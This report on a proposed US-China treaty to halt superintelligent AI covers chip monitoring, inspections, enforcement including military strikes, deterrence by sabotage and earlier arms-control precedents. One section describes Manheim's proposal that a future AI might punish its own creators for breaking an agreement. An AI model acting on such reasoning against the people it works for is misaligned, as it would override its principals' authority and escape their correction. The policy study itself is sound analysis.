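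Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that would make records harder to change afterward. It would compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all the data entering or leaving a data center. Inspectors would keep only the fingerprints. If they later asked for some of the original data, they could detect any alteration because it would change the fingerprint. Optical splitters would let each side check the other's equipment, so neither would have to trust a processor the other had supplied.

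The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway would make it hard to send the results of a forbidden run out over the network, but it would not stop the run itself. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying the results out of the building, and the gateway would not help at an undeclared site.

### Chips that report on themselves

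Chips could eventually do much of this checking themselves. Some AI chips, including the H100, already have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that this technology needs more research before governments can rely on it, partly because an attacker can learn protected information from a chip's timing and power use.

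Another option is to seal an ordinary AI chip in a box with a separate security processor, which would monitor or restrict the chip's work. Opening the box would destroy the chip. Engineers could fit such boxes to existing chips, and the security processor could be much simpler than the AI chip. But each government would have to believe that the other had not hidden a flaw in the device. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check a chip for such flaws, which found that none was sufficient on its own against a highly capable adversary.

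Cryptography can remove the need to trust hardware. An operator could publish a mathematical proof that its chips had run a particular program, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies the amount of computation needed to produce these proofs as the main obstacle. Methods that need less computation, such as repeating parts of a training run, provide only statistical evidence.

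### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 how long each method would take to develop, assuming that a government might spend billions of dollars trying to defeat it.

| Method | Time needed | Intrusiveness | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Under 1 year | Low | Chips nobody reports |
| Counting chips on site | Under 1 year | Medium; foreign inspectors enter | Undeclared sites; what chips compute |
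| Cameras | Technology exists | Medium | What chips compute |
| Checks at data center exits | Under 2 years | Medium | What chips compute |
| Satellite pictures | Under 1 year | Low | Small clusters; the type of chip |
| Inspection of chip factories | Technology exists | High; exposes manufacturing secrets | Unknown factories; chips already sold |
| Location signals from chips | 2–4 years | Low | Chips that are offline |
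| Limits on links between chips | Under 1 year | Medium; no access to code | Training inside a group |
| Power and network signatures | Under 2 years | High at first; inspectors read code | Some disguised training; the purpose of inference |
| Records of chip use | Under 1 year | High | False or missing entries |
| Repeating recorded work | 1–5 years | High; needs code, data and models | Work nobody recorded |
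| Sealed security processors | 2–5 years | Low once installed | Hidden flaws; chips without them |
| Chips suited only to inference | 1–4 years | Low | Training on older chips |
| Switching chips off | Under 1 year | High; stops legitimate work | Chips elsewhere |

The tests on H200s have since turned power signatures from a proposal into a working experiment. Built-in security has advanced less. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since an early 2024 report, which estimated that developing mechanisms that could resist a capable government would take two to five years.

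In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view after reviewing the research and interviewing 18 experts. They expect that governments could get around chip-based and sensor-based checks until the technology improves substantially. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start sooner, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

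A treaty signed soon would therefore depend heavily on inspectors on site, who can make up for much of the missing technology by counting chips, examining cables and reading code. If the inspectors still couldn't tell what a site was doing, the MIRI draft would require the site's chips to be switched off.

### Surprise visits and secrets

The MIRI draft provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the Executive Council, and officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. These searches would be especially important for small clusters, since 16 H100s fit in two servers.

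Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, so inspections could follow up good intelligence but not replace it. Every council member would have to consent to an inspection, so either the United States or China could block one on its own territory, though the other side could learn something from the refusal. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors. These rules protect the two governments from harassment, but they weaken inspections in the countries where a secret project would be most dangerous.

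Both countries would have secrets to protect. An inspector who can read a company's training code could help a competitor copy it, and military data centers may hold intelligence or weapons research. Even a power sensor could be used for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used similar physical measurements to recover a model's design and parameters.

The MIRI draft would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. This might make the treaty acceptable to armed forces, but a government hiding a training run would have good reason to put it on a military base. Restricting the links between chips might be a reasonable compromise there, because inspectors could examine the cables without seeing the data. Each group of linked chips would have to be too small to finish a forbidden run between visits.

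## Who decides, and what happens after a breach

After inspectors report their findings, governments must decide whether there was a breach and what to do about it. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council makes these decisions, and the United States and China must agree on every decision to act. The Council also sets policy, pays the treaty's regular budget, and appoints the Director-General, who runs the technical body for a four-year term that the Council can renew once or cut short. Either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. Other parties may join the Council's discussions by invitation, but they cannot vote.

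### One suspected breach

Suppose Arvenia, an invented country, has joined the treaty but has no seat on the Council. A technician reports that a company there is hiding 5,000 H100s. The technical body must pass the report to the United States and China. The United States then raises its concern with Arvenia, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar reply. Scher and colleagues chose five days because AI can change quickly, and they think even that may be too long.

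If the explanation is unconvincing, the Council can have the technical body gather documents and hold closed technical meetings. It can also order a challenge inspection, and Arvenia must then admit the inspectors within 24 hours. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, the hidden chips would reach the draft's training limit in

10²⁴ ÷ (5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 5 × 10⁵ seconds,

or just under six days. The company could therefore finish a run of that size before anyone came through the door. A run a hundred times larger would take 19 months, so the procedure is quick enough for the biggest projects. For smaller ones, a party could save time by requesting an inspection at once, which the draft permits.

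If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, restrict Arvenia's AI work or make it give up chips. It can also call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on an AI project, seizure of its chips and military strikes on its data centers. Except in emergencies, states should first try trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that uses force must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the government, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

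A party with "credible evidence" of a project aimed at ASI may take Protective Actions without the Council's permission, and the Council reviews them afterward. A single government can therefore decide to bomb a site, although two must agree before inspectors can visit it. Scher and colleagues argue that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, and they hope the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling. But the draft doesn't define credible evidence, and a government with poor intelligence could declare an emergency before Arvenia had answered.

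### When the accused state is on the Council

If the hidden chips were in China, the Council could do very little. China could refuse the inspection, block a finding against itself and keep the Council from calling for sanctions. The United States could do the same for a company in Texas. Whistleblowers would be less protected too, because the Council also decides whether a government has illegally punished one.

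The other power would still have its own intelligence and everything the technical body knows, and it could impose sanctions by itself or take Protective Actions. The treaty gives its two most important members information and rules of conduct, but no judge for disputes between them. If the United States bombed a Chinese data center, for example, the Council could not condemn the strike without an American vote.

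Taking away the accused state's vote would not help while the Council has two members, since the other member would then decide alone. A larger council could use the rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes. Scher and colleagues modeled their inspections on the convention's but require unanimous approval. The convention's rule would make the treaty much stronger if the United States and China were willing to join on those terms.

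### Changing the treaty and leaving it

The Council's two members can amend the treaty for every party by agreeing between themselves. Other parties may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council can ignore their proposals. Because both members must agree, either one can stop the other from relaxing the limits, perhaps for decades.

A state can withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During that year, it must place its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under Council-approved control or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for this requirement. Even after the state leaves, the parties may take Protective Actions against it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build ASI.

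A small country might comply, but the United States would have to give up most of its AI industry to leave the treaty. A government that withdrew because it felt threatened would have little reason to do that. If it kept a million H100s, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days, so a year's warning would help the other countries only if they were prepared to act on it.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers that they left out of their proposal. The two powers could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. They could also make new chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses, or put data centers in third countries that could seize them. These measures would make it harder to leave the treaty and race to build superintelligent AI, but in an unrelated crisis a rival could also use them to switch off the AI that hospitals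 and banks rely on.

Destroying existing chips and the factories that make them would give the most protection, because a state that changed its mind might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The draft allows for much less warning time so that people can keep using current AI.

### An agency or a UN body

The version of the treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies gives no country a veto over inspections. Any eight of its council's 15 members can order one, so the ten elected members could send inspectors to an American or Chinese site over the objections of all five permanent members. The accused state could stall by rejecting the proposed inspectors. A conference of all parties, with one vote each, sets overall policy and the budget. Amendments are harder to pass than in the US-China version because any party can block one.

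This is closer to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its board of 35 governments can find a state in breach by majority vote. The board can then report the state to the UN Security Council, but it cannot impose sanctions or authorize force itself.

| Body | Who votes | What a decision needs | Can an accused great power block it? |
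|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft's Executive Council | US and China at first | Agreement of all members | Yes |
| Proposed superintelligence agency | 15 states | Usually a majority | No, but it can reject inspectors |
| IAEA board | 35 states | Usually a majority | No, but the board can't order sanctions |
| UN Security Council | 15 states | Nine votes and no veto | Yes, if it is a permanent member |

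The Security Council's great advantage is that it can bind every member of the United Nations, including states that reject a treaty. It could also create an inspection body. Every member state has a vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions generally do not bind them. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of the next UN Secretary-General critical. A Secretary-General can bring a dangerous AI project to the Security Council's attention, but has no vote there.

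An agency would be the better judge, because a majority of states could find that a great power had broken the treaty. The finding would not force China or the United States to stop, but the Netherlands could respond by withholding chipmaking machines, and other governments could be less likely to dismiss the accusation as a rival's propaganda.

### What the UN Charter says about force

The MIRI draft presents Protective Actions as self-defense. The UN Charter bars states from using or threatening force against one another, as the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* explains. The two exceptions are force authorized by the Security Council and self-defense against an armed attack.

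Training a model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen, but far fewer accept force against a danger that might develop later, which is usually what an unfinished training run would be. Supporters of the draft can reply that once an ASI is ready to attack, it is too late to defend against it. That is a serious reason to change the law, but it doesn't show that the law already allows the strike.

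The treaty could not easily provide the missing permission. Its members might agree to allow strikes on their own territory, but lawyers dispute whether a government can consent years in advance to an attack it may oppose when it happens. The Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it, and countries that never joined the treaty have not agreed to its terms.

Future of Citizenship's *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* (2026) discusses a related problem, using force to stop rogue AI. Even if no government controlled the AI, bombing the servers it ran on would be an attack on some country's territory. The United States and several other governments claim a right to strike armed groups in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop them. Other governments reject that claim and would probably reject it for AI too.

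Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' warnings warrant urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. The clearest legal basis for using force would be a UN Security Council resolution, adopted in advance, that defined which AI projects threaten international peace and what states may do about them. Any of the five permanent members could veto it.

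Governments do not always wait for a legal basis before using force. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. According to the Center for International Policy, neither exception to the UN Charter's ban on force applied, and *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (Just Security, 2026) calls the attack a clear violation of the Charter. A government that feared for its survival might bomb a data center despite such opinions. It would risk losing allies, and the bombed country could claim self-defense in striking back.

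Iran struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026. In *Bombing Clouds*, Buzatu (2026) argues that a commercial data center supporting military AI may sometimes be a lawful military objective. That data center may also serve hospitals and banks. The agency version of the treaty calls for states to keep AI chips apart from other computers. A strike on the AI chips would then do less harm to civilians, except those who depended on the AI itself.

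### Deterrence by sabotage

States could threaten one another's AI projects without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think a great power would sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence rather than let that rival dominate it. If each side expects this, neither has much to gain from an all-out race. They say that MAIM may soon exist and that they are not advocating attacks. Sabotage might begin with cyberattacks and tampering with models and end with the destruction of data centers, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).

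Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step obviously justifies an attack. A rival might hide its project underground or rebuild it after a strike. The threat of sabotage may also be hard to believe. In 2018 the United States left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, so China might accept the risk of American superintelligence rather than risk nuclear war. Deterrence also depends on both governments understanding it, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that someone may not know about it.

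Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND object that sabotage may not even be much of a punishment. A state that gives up its project loses the project, and so does a state whose rival destroys it. The earlier game between two states can make this exact. At a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, holding back was worth 60 and developing alone was worth 80. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage succeeds and returns both states to 60, and let *c* be the extra cost to the state that tried. Developing is then worth

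80(1 − *s*) + (60 − *c*)*s*,

which is less than 60 only if *c* is greater than 20(1 − *s*) ÷ *s*. If sabotage works half the time, the extra cost must exceed 20. If it works four times in five, 5 is enough. But if there is no extra cost, a state loses nothing by trying, however good the saboteurs are.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a state racing for ASI would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, and that its rivals would take this as proof of hostile intent and escalate. They also say critics have misread the nuclear comparison, because MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. A saboteur therefore doesn't need to survive a first strike, and the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who carried it out.

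They propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line. They say that in most projections such research would take months or years to produce ASI, which leaves enough time to disrupt it. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, thinks it could take days or weeks. It has also become harder to tell when the line is crossed since they proposed it, because AI now does a growing share of research at the leading companies and there will be no obvious sign when the last human stops contributing.

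Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that the danger comes from the race itself. Governments that fear a rival's ASI may attack whether or not anyone has published a theory about it, and agreed warnings and gradual steps would be safer than improvisation. But each side would need to see what the other was doing, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* stresses. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and recommend inspections and other verification. MAIM then looks more like a way to enforce a treaty between the United States and China than an alternative to one.

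With or without a treaty, force works only under certain conditions. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an agreement whose members would bomb a rogue data center rests on the assumption that they can detect some level of AI progress and interrupt it soon enough to prevent a smarter-than-human system. These conditions are easiest to meet against a weak country that needs thousands of imported chips. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a united front of great powers could deter even a leader who thought superintelligent AI was harmless. That seems plausible for a small state, but the argument has little bearing on a race started by one of the great powers.

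### Letting a future AI punish cheaters

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes that if someone breaks an agreement on ASI, the ASI they build could enforce it against them. Governments and companies would publicly agree that anyone who breaks a widely endorsed agreement on ASI should lose more than they gain from the breach. A future ASI would learn of this from its training data. If it shared ordinary human ideas of fairness, it might refuse to reward its creators or even punish them.

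In the same game, suppose the ASI might take away the 100 that a successful cheater expected to gain. At a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, cheating would stop being worthwhile once the cheater thought the chance of this was above about 21 percent. The agreement would need no inspectors, and it could reinforce any rules governments had already made.

A cheater could try to build an AI that obeyed its maker and ignored all such promises. Manheim answers that an AI with no regard for commitments would be dangerous to its own creators, and hopes that most people would not want one. But a government confident that it could control such an AI might want one. The punishment would also come only after someone had built the ASI, when the main danger had already arrived. Many people would also be uneasy about asking a machine to punish people. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives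 at least marginally.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a related but more modest idea. Developers would design AI agents to follow instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. An agent could then refuse to help with AI research that the treaty forbids. A state determined to cheat would use agents without this restriction, so the method would work best against companies and officials that break the treaty without their government's support.

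### Who would hold the power

The US-China version would give two governments a great deal of control over everyone else. They could rewrite the treaty, including the terms on which other countries may own large numbers of AI chips. They would also keep much of their lead. A country that had never trained a frontier model could not start, and would have to use existing ones, many of them American or Chinese. Adding members to the Council would help, but the Council decides whether to add them.

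Monitoring chips and researchers would also give governments tools they could use against their own people. The technical body could not withhold any information from the American and Chinese verification teams, which would build on the two countries' intelligence services.

Scher and colleagues expect worse from a race, because if a company built an ASI that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. A halt would give countries time to build institutions that could prevent this. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

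This argument won't persuade someone who doubts that ASI is coming. The existing American powers also offer little reassurance, because people have abused surveillance powers before, and a treaty would expand such powers in countries whose courts offer less protection than America's.

Scher and colleagues suggest control by several countries, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. Their draft also protects confidential information, lets a researcher's home government oversee interviews, and requires a public explanation for the use of force. But "several countries" could mean two that both benefit from the arrangement, reports on researchers go to the Council rather than the public, and a researcher may be afraid of the home government overseeing the interview.

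The draft creates no independent court to hear complaints from individuals and sets no expiry date for the monitoring powers. It doesn't say what would stop an intelligence service from using treaty data to find a dissident, or a trade ministry from passing a company's secrets to its competitor. Negotiators could limit the data to enforcing the treaty, let an outside panel audit its use, and make the most intrusive powers lapse unless the parties renewed them. People who want a halt lasting decades would find the expiry dates hardest to accept, because each renewal would give a government that no longer supported the treaty a chance to weaken it.

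## How well earlier treaties on dangerous technology have worked

Supporters of a treaty on superintelligent AI often point out that states have restrained dangerous technologies before. Presenting an early version of the MIRI draft in 2025, Scher argued that these precedents show such a treaty is not absurd, but don't make it normal or easy.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognized five nuclear-armed states and barred every other member from having nuclear weapons. In return, those members could use nuclear power if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today: the five recognized by the treaty; India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined; and North Korea,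 which joined and then left. No other member has left, and no country has built a nuclear weapon while under the treaty's inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from the Washington think tank CSIS.

North Korea did much of the preparation for its nuclear bomb while it was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1992 inspectors analyzed samples and found that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect, and claimed in 2003 that it had to give only one more day's notice. It tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after inspectors caught the false declaration. Other governments had not been able to agree on anything that stopped the program.

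Inspectors have had more trouble with undeclared sites. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret bomb program, partly at a complex the IAEA regularly visited. The agency later gained wider powers in states that accept them, but an Iranian opposition group, rather than inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. After years of sanctions, Iran accepted limits and closer monitoring in 2015. The United States left that deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Inspectors reported that Iran kept to the limits at first, but it then began to exceed them.

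A government may also obstruct inspectors even when it has nothing to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that Iraq did this after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use inspectors' findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments that Iraq had ended its weapons programs, which contributed to the 2003 war.

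It is hard to tell whether the NPT restrained its members or mainly attracted states that didn't want the bomb. Of 13 statistical studies listed in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link. The most careful, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, compared members with similar non-members and accounted for how likely each was to join. It estimated the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside. Over ten years at those rates, about half of the non-members would start a program, compared with 11 percent of the members. The treaty probably did help. No study can fully measure leaders' private intentions, which a government that wants the bomb will conceal, but differences in those intentions would have to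 be quite large to reverse the result.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Members destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, while the convention's inspectors watched. The United States finished last, in July 2023.

Inspectors could not supervise the destruction of weapons that a government had not declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stock, but its forces went on using sarin and chlorine. In 2021 the other members suspended some of its rights, including its vote. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, a year after Russia had finished destroying its declared stock, but Russia denied it.

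Members have also been reluctant to use the convention's strongest tool, the challenge inspection. Nobody requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A government may fear embarrassment if the search finds nothing, or a retaliatory request to search its own sites. An AI treaty that relied on surprise visits to find small clusters would need governments to be much more willing to request them.

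The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and secretly built a very large biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments learned the details of the program only after scientists began to defect in 1989.

Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect companies' secrets. Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative* that governments disagreed about biodefense and export controls. The technology made these disputes worse, because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

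### New START

The United States and Russia limited their long-range nuclear weapons under New START, which took effect in February 2011. Each could deploy at most 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, credit a series of treaties between the two countries with large cuts in their stockpiles since the Cold War.

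Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia then refused to resume them. The commission meant to settle disputes could decide only by consensus, and it held no session after October 2021. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine.

Both countries said they would still observe the limits. The US State Department found no large-scale violation, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, and long-range nuclear weapons had no treaty limit for the first time since 1972. If both countries loaded every missile and bomber to capacity, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, but the federation considers that highly unlikely.

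Nothing has replaced New START. In late September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

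China's growing arsenal has made another two-country treaty with Russia less attractive to the United States. China has never accepted limits on its long-range nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative cites a US estimate that its stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020, to just over 600 warheads. A US-China agreement on AI could weaken in the same way if a third country began to catch up.

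### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful precedent is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. The ozone layer protects life from ultraviolet light. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Earth's protective layer of trust and unity*, 197 countries adopted the treaty and later amended it to cover 96 substances. Members have ended more than 99 percent of the production and use of ozone-destroying chemicals.

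Scientists had warned about CFCs since 1974, but the 1985 discovery of a hole in the ozone layer above Antarctica did much to bring governments to an agreement, as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* explains. Chemical companies also had less reason to resist international limits because they could expect to sell substitutes to the same customers. DuPont, the largest producer, dropped its opposition in 1986.

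Scientists could detect violations of the CFC ban by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Air measurements would not reveal a secret AI training run, because it releases no such gas.

Leading AI companies have no comparable substitute for more capable models. They could keep selling existing ones, but investors have put in money expecting better ones. Scher contrasted a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's value of $4 trillion in 2025. This exaggerates the difference, since a company's share value reflects many years of expected profits. Scher's own rough estimate was that the AI industry was about 30 times as large as the CFC market, which is still a much bigger industry to persuade.

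### Evidence from many treaties

Researchers have also looked for patterns across many treaties, because famous cases can mislead. A 2022 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found 224 quantitative studies of treaties and combined the results of the 82 that reported them in enough detail. Mathieu Poirier, who co-wrote the study, said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the analysis covered 53 treaties. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and the sea had no measurable effect on average.

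Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to help. Poirier defined it as the possibility of a specific penalty from a court, committee or other legal authority. Systems for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. Treaties also did better when few countries negotiated them, and their effects were strongest around the time of signing. Poirier and Hoffman conclude in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

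The MIRI draft could have the same problem, because its two most important members could each veto a penalty against themselves. It has the advantage that only two governments would have to agree on the text.

The study has important limits as a guide to arms control. It left out treaties between only two countries, such as New START. An average effect near zero can include a treaty that worked very well, and a lack of measurable effect may only mean that the data were too poor to detect one. The finding on enforcement is a correlation, and governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply.

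The result on oversight doesn't show that inspectors are useless, because oversight in many human rights treaties means that governments send reports to a committee, which is very different from counting warheads at a missile base. Wasil and colleagues studied five security agreements closely and concluded that strong verification was essential. The Soviet biological weapons program supports that conclusion. North Korea's case supports Poirier and Hoffman's point that finding a violation is not enough.

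### Would AI be easier or harder to control?

AI differs from the earlier technologies on most of the features that helped or hindered a treaty.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | CFCs | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Large plants and bases; some secret sites | Ordinary-looking laboratories | Gases measurable in the air | Large data centers visible; small clusters hidden |
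| Producers | A few governments | Many laboratories could try | Chemical companies | A few chipmakers and leading AI companies |
| Civilian value | Mainly electricity | Medicine and food | Cooling and sprays, with substitutes | Uses throughout the economy |
| Gain from cheating | Large for a first bomb, small for one more | Uncertain | Commercial profit | Possibly decisive, possibly fatal to the cheater |
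| Demonstrated harm | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Natural epidemics and accidents | Ozone hole | Cyberattacks, but no catastrophe |

The largest AI projects are about as visible as nuclear plants, but smaller ones are harder to see. A bigger problem is that inspectors might learn other secrets by accident. Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies in *Dual Use Deception* and found that agreements were most difficult when military and civilian versions looked alike and the technology was in wide use. A nuclear power plant can hide bomb-making, but it stands apart from the rest of the economy, so inspecting it reveals few other secrets. Warships are part of a huge shipping industry, but they are easy to recognize, so governments could check the battleship limits of the 1920s with spies instead of inspectors.

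Anti-satellite weapons had both problems, and American and Soviet negotiators never agreed to ban them. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to end up in the same "dead zone". They suggest governing how states use such technologies instead of which ones they possess, though governments could then respond only after the damage was done.

A treaty on ASI would mainly target large training runs, which are easier to recognize than military software. Daley places the computing behind frontier AI between missile silos and biotechnology in how hard it is to inspect. This computing needs chips, power and cooling on an industrial scale, but the same data center may serve customers, spies and the army. If training becomes much more efficient, AI will become harder to inspect, more like biotechnology.

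Few factories can make AI chips, which makes AI easier to control at first. But private companies own most of the technology, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. A government can order its army to dismantle a missile more easily than it can persuade an industry to give up its main product. A finished model is also easier to copy than a bomb.

AI's civilian value makes it harder to restrain. The NPT could offer countries nuclear power in exchange for giving up weapons. Scher observes that more powerful AI systems tend to be both more useful and more dangerous. An AI treaty would therefore have to withhold some of the benefits.

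The advantage from cheating could be the most serious difference. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state secretly tries to arm, and its rival may detect the attempt. Let *a* be the chance that the attempt succeeds before the rival can react, *t* the chance that the rival detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, *G* the gain from success compared with being punished, *k* the cost of trying, and *S* the most the cheater could lose if the agreement collapsed. If future payoffs count about as much as present ones, an agreement that relies on intelligence alone can hold only if

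*S* × [*a* + *t*(1 − *a*)] ≥ *aG* − *k*.

Suppose *a* is 10 percent, *k* is 5 and *S* is 40. If success is worth 200, the agreement can hold with a detection chance of about 31 percent. If success is worth 500, the right side is 45 and the left side can never exceed 40, so even certain detection would not be enough. Quicker detection could help by giving the cheater less time. If that lowered *a* to 5 percent, a detection chance of about 47 percent would be enough.

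A few extra warheads gave Russia little advantage over a country that already had more than a thousand. A state that thinks it can control ASI might see the advantage of building it as closer to that of 500 extra warheads. A state that expects ASI to kill its makers too would see no advantage in building it, which is why Scher regards AI as potentially easier to restrain than nuclear weapons in this one respect. Restraint therefore depends heavily on whether governments share that fear.

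They have less reason to share it than they had with earlier technologies, because nobody has seen an ASI do anything. The attack on Hugging Face was a real failure of control, but it showed the danger far less clearly than Hiroshima or the ozone hole did. With ASI, a demonstration as clear as those might come too late for a treaty.

### What analogy cannot prove

Most people count the NPT as a success even though four more states got the bomb. If supporters of an ASI treaty are right about the danger, a single failure could be fatal. Suppose 20 countries were able to attempt ASI, and each had the same 1.14 percent yearly chance of trying that Fuhrmann and Lupu found among NPT members. If their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would try in a given year would be

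1 − (1 − 0.0114)²⁰ ≈ 20 percent.

Over ten years it would be about 90 percent. Inspectors or sabotage might stop an attempt before it succeeds, but a treaty that worked as well as the NPT would still have to stop some attempts.

Some of the known successes were also easy cases. Coe and Vaynman found that most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning all nuclear tests in 1963, Washington wanted seven inspections a year and Moscow offered three. They left underground tests out of the treaty they signed that year because only those tests required inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification since the Second World War, but only two major ones for other weapons.

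People can also choose the precedent that suits them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how researchers have compared possible AI institutions with bodies for arms control, civil aviation, climate science and particle physics. The choice matters because a civil aviation body has never had to stop a great power from building something it badly wanted.

A lack of precedent doesn't prove that an agreement is impossible. For decades the Soviet Union resisted letting American inspectors into its military sites, but in 1987 it agreed to highly intrusive inspections under a treaty that banned a whole class of missiles.

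## Economic uses a treaty would leave open, and what a halt would cost

Governments would find a halt easier to accept if they could stop the development of more capable AI without giving up everyday uses of AI. The MIRI draft would allow this mainly by leaving existing models and small training runs alone. Scher and colleagues also want to encourage research on particular applications, such as new materials, climate models and robots for specific tasks, as long as it doesn't make AI more capable in general.

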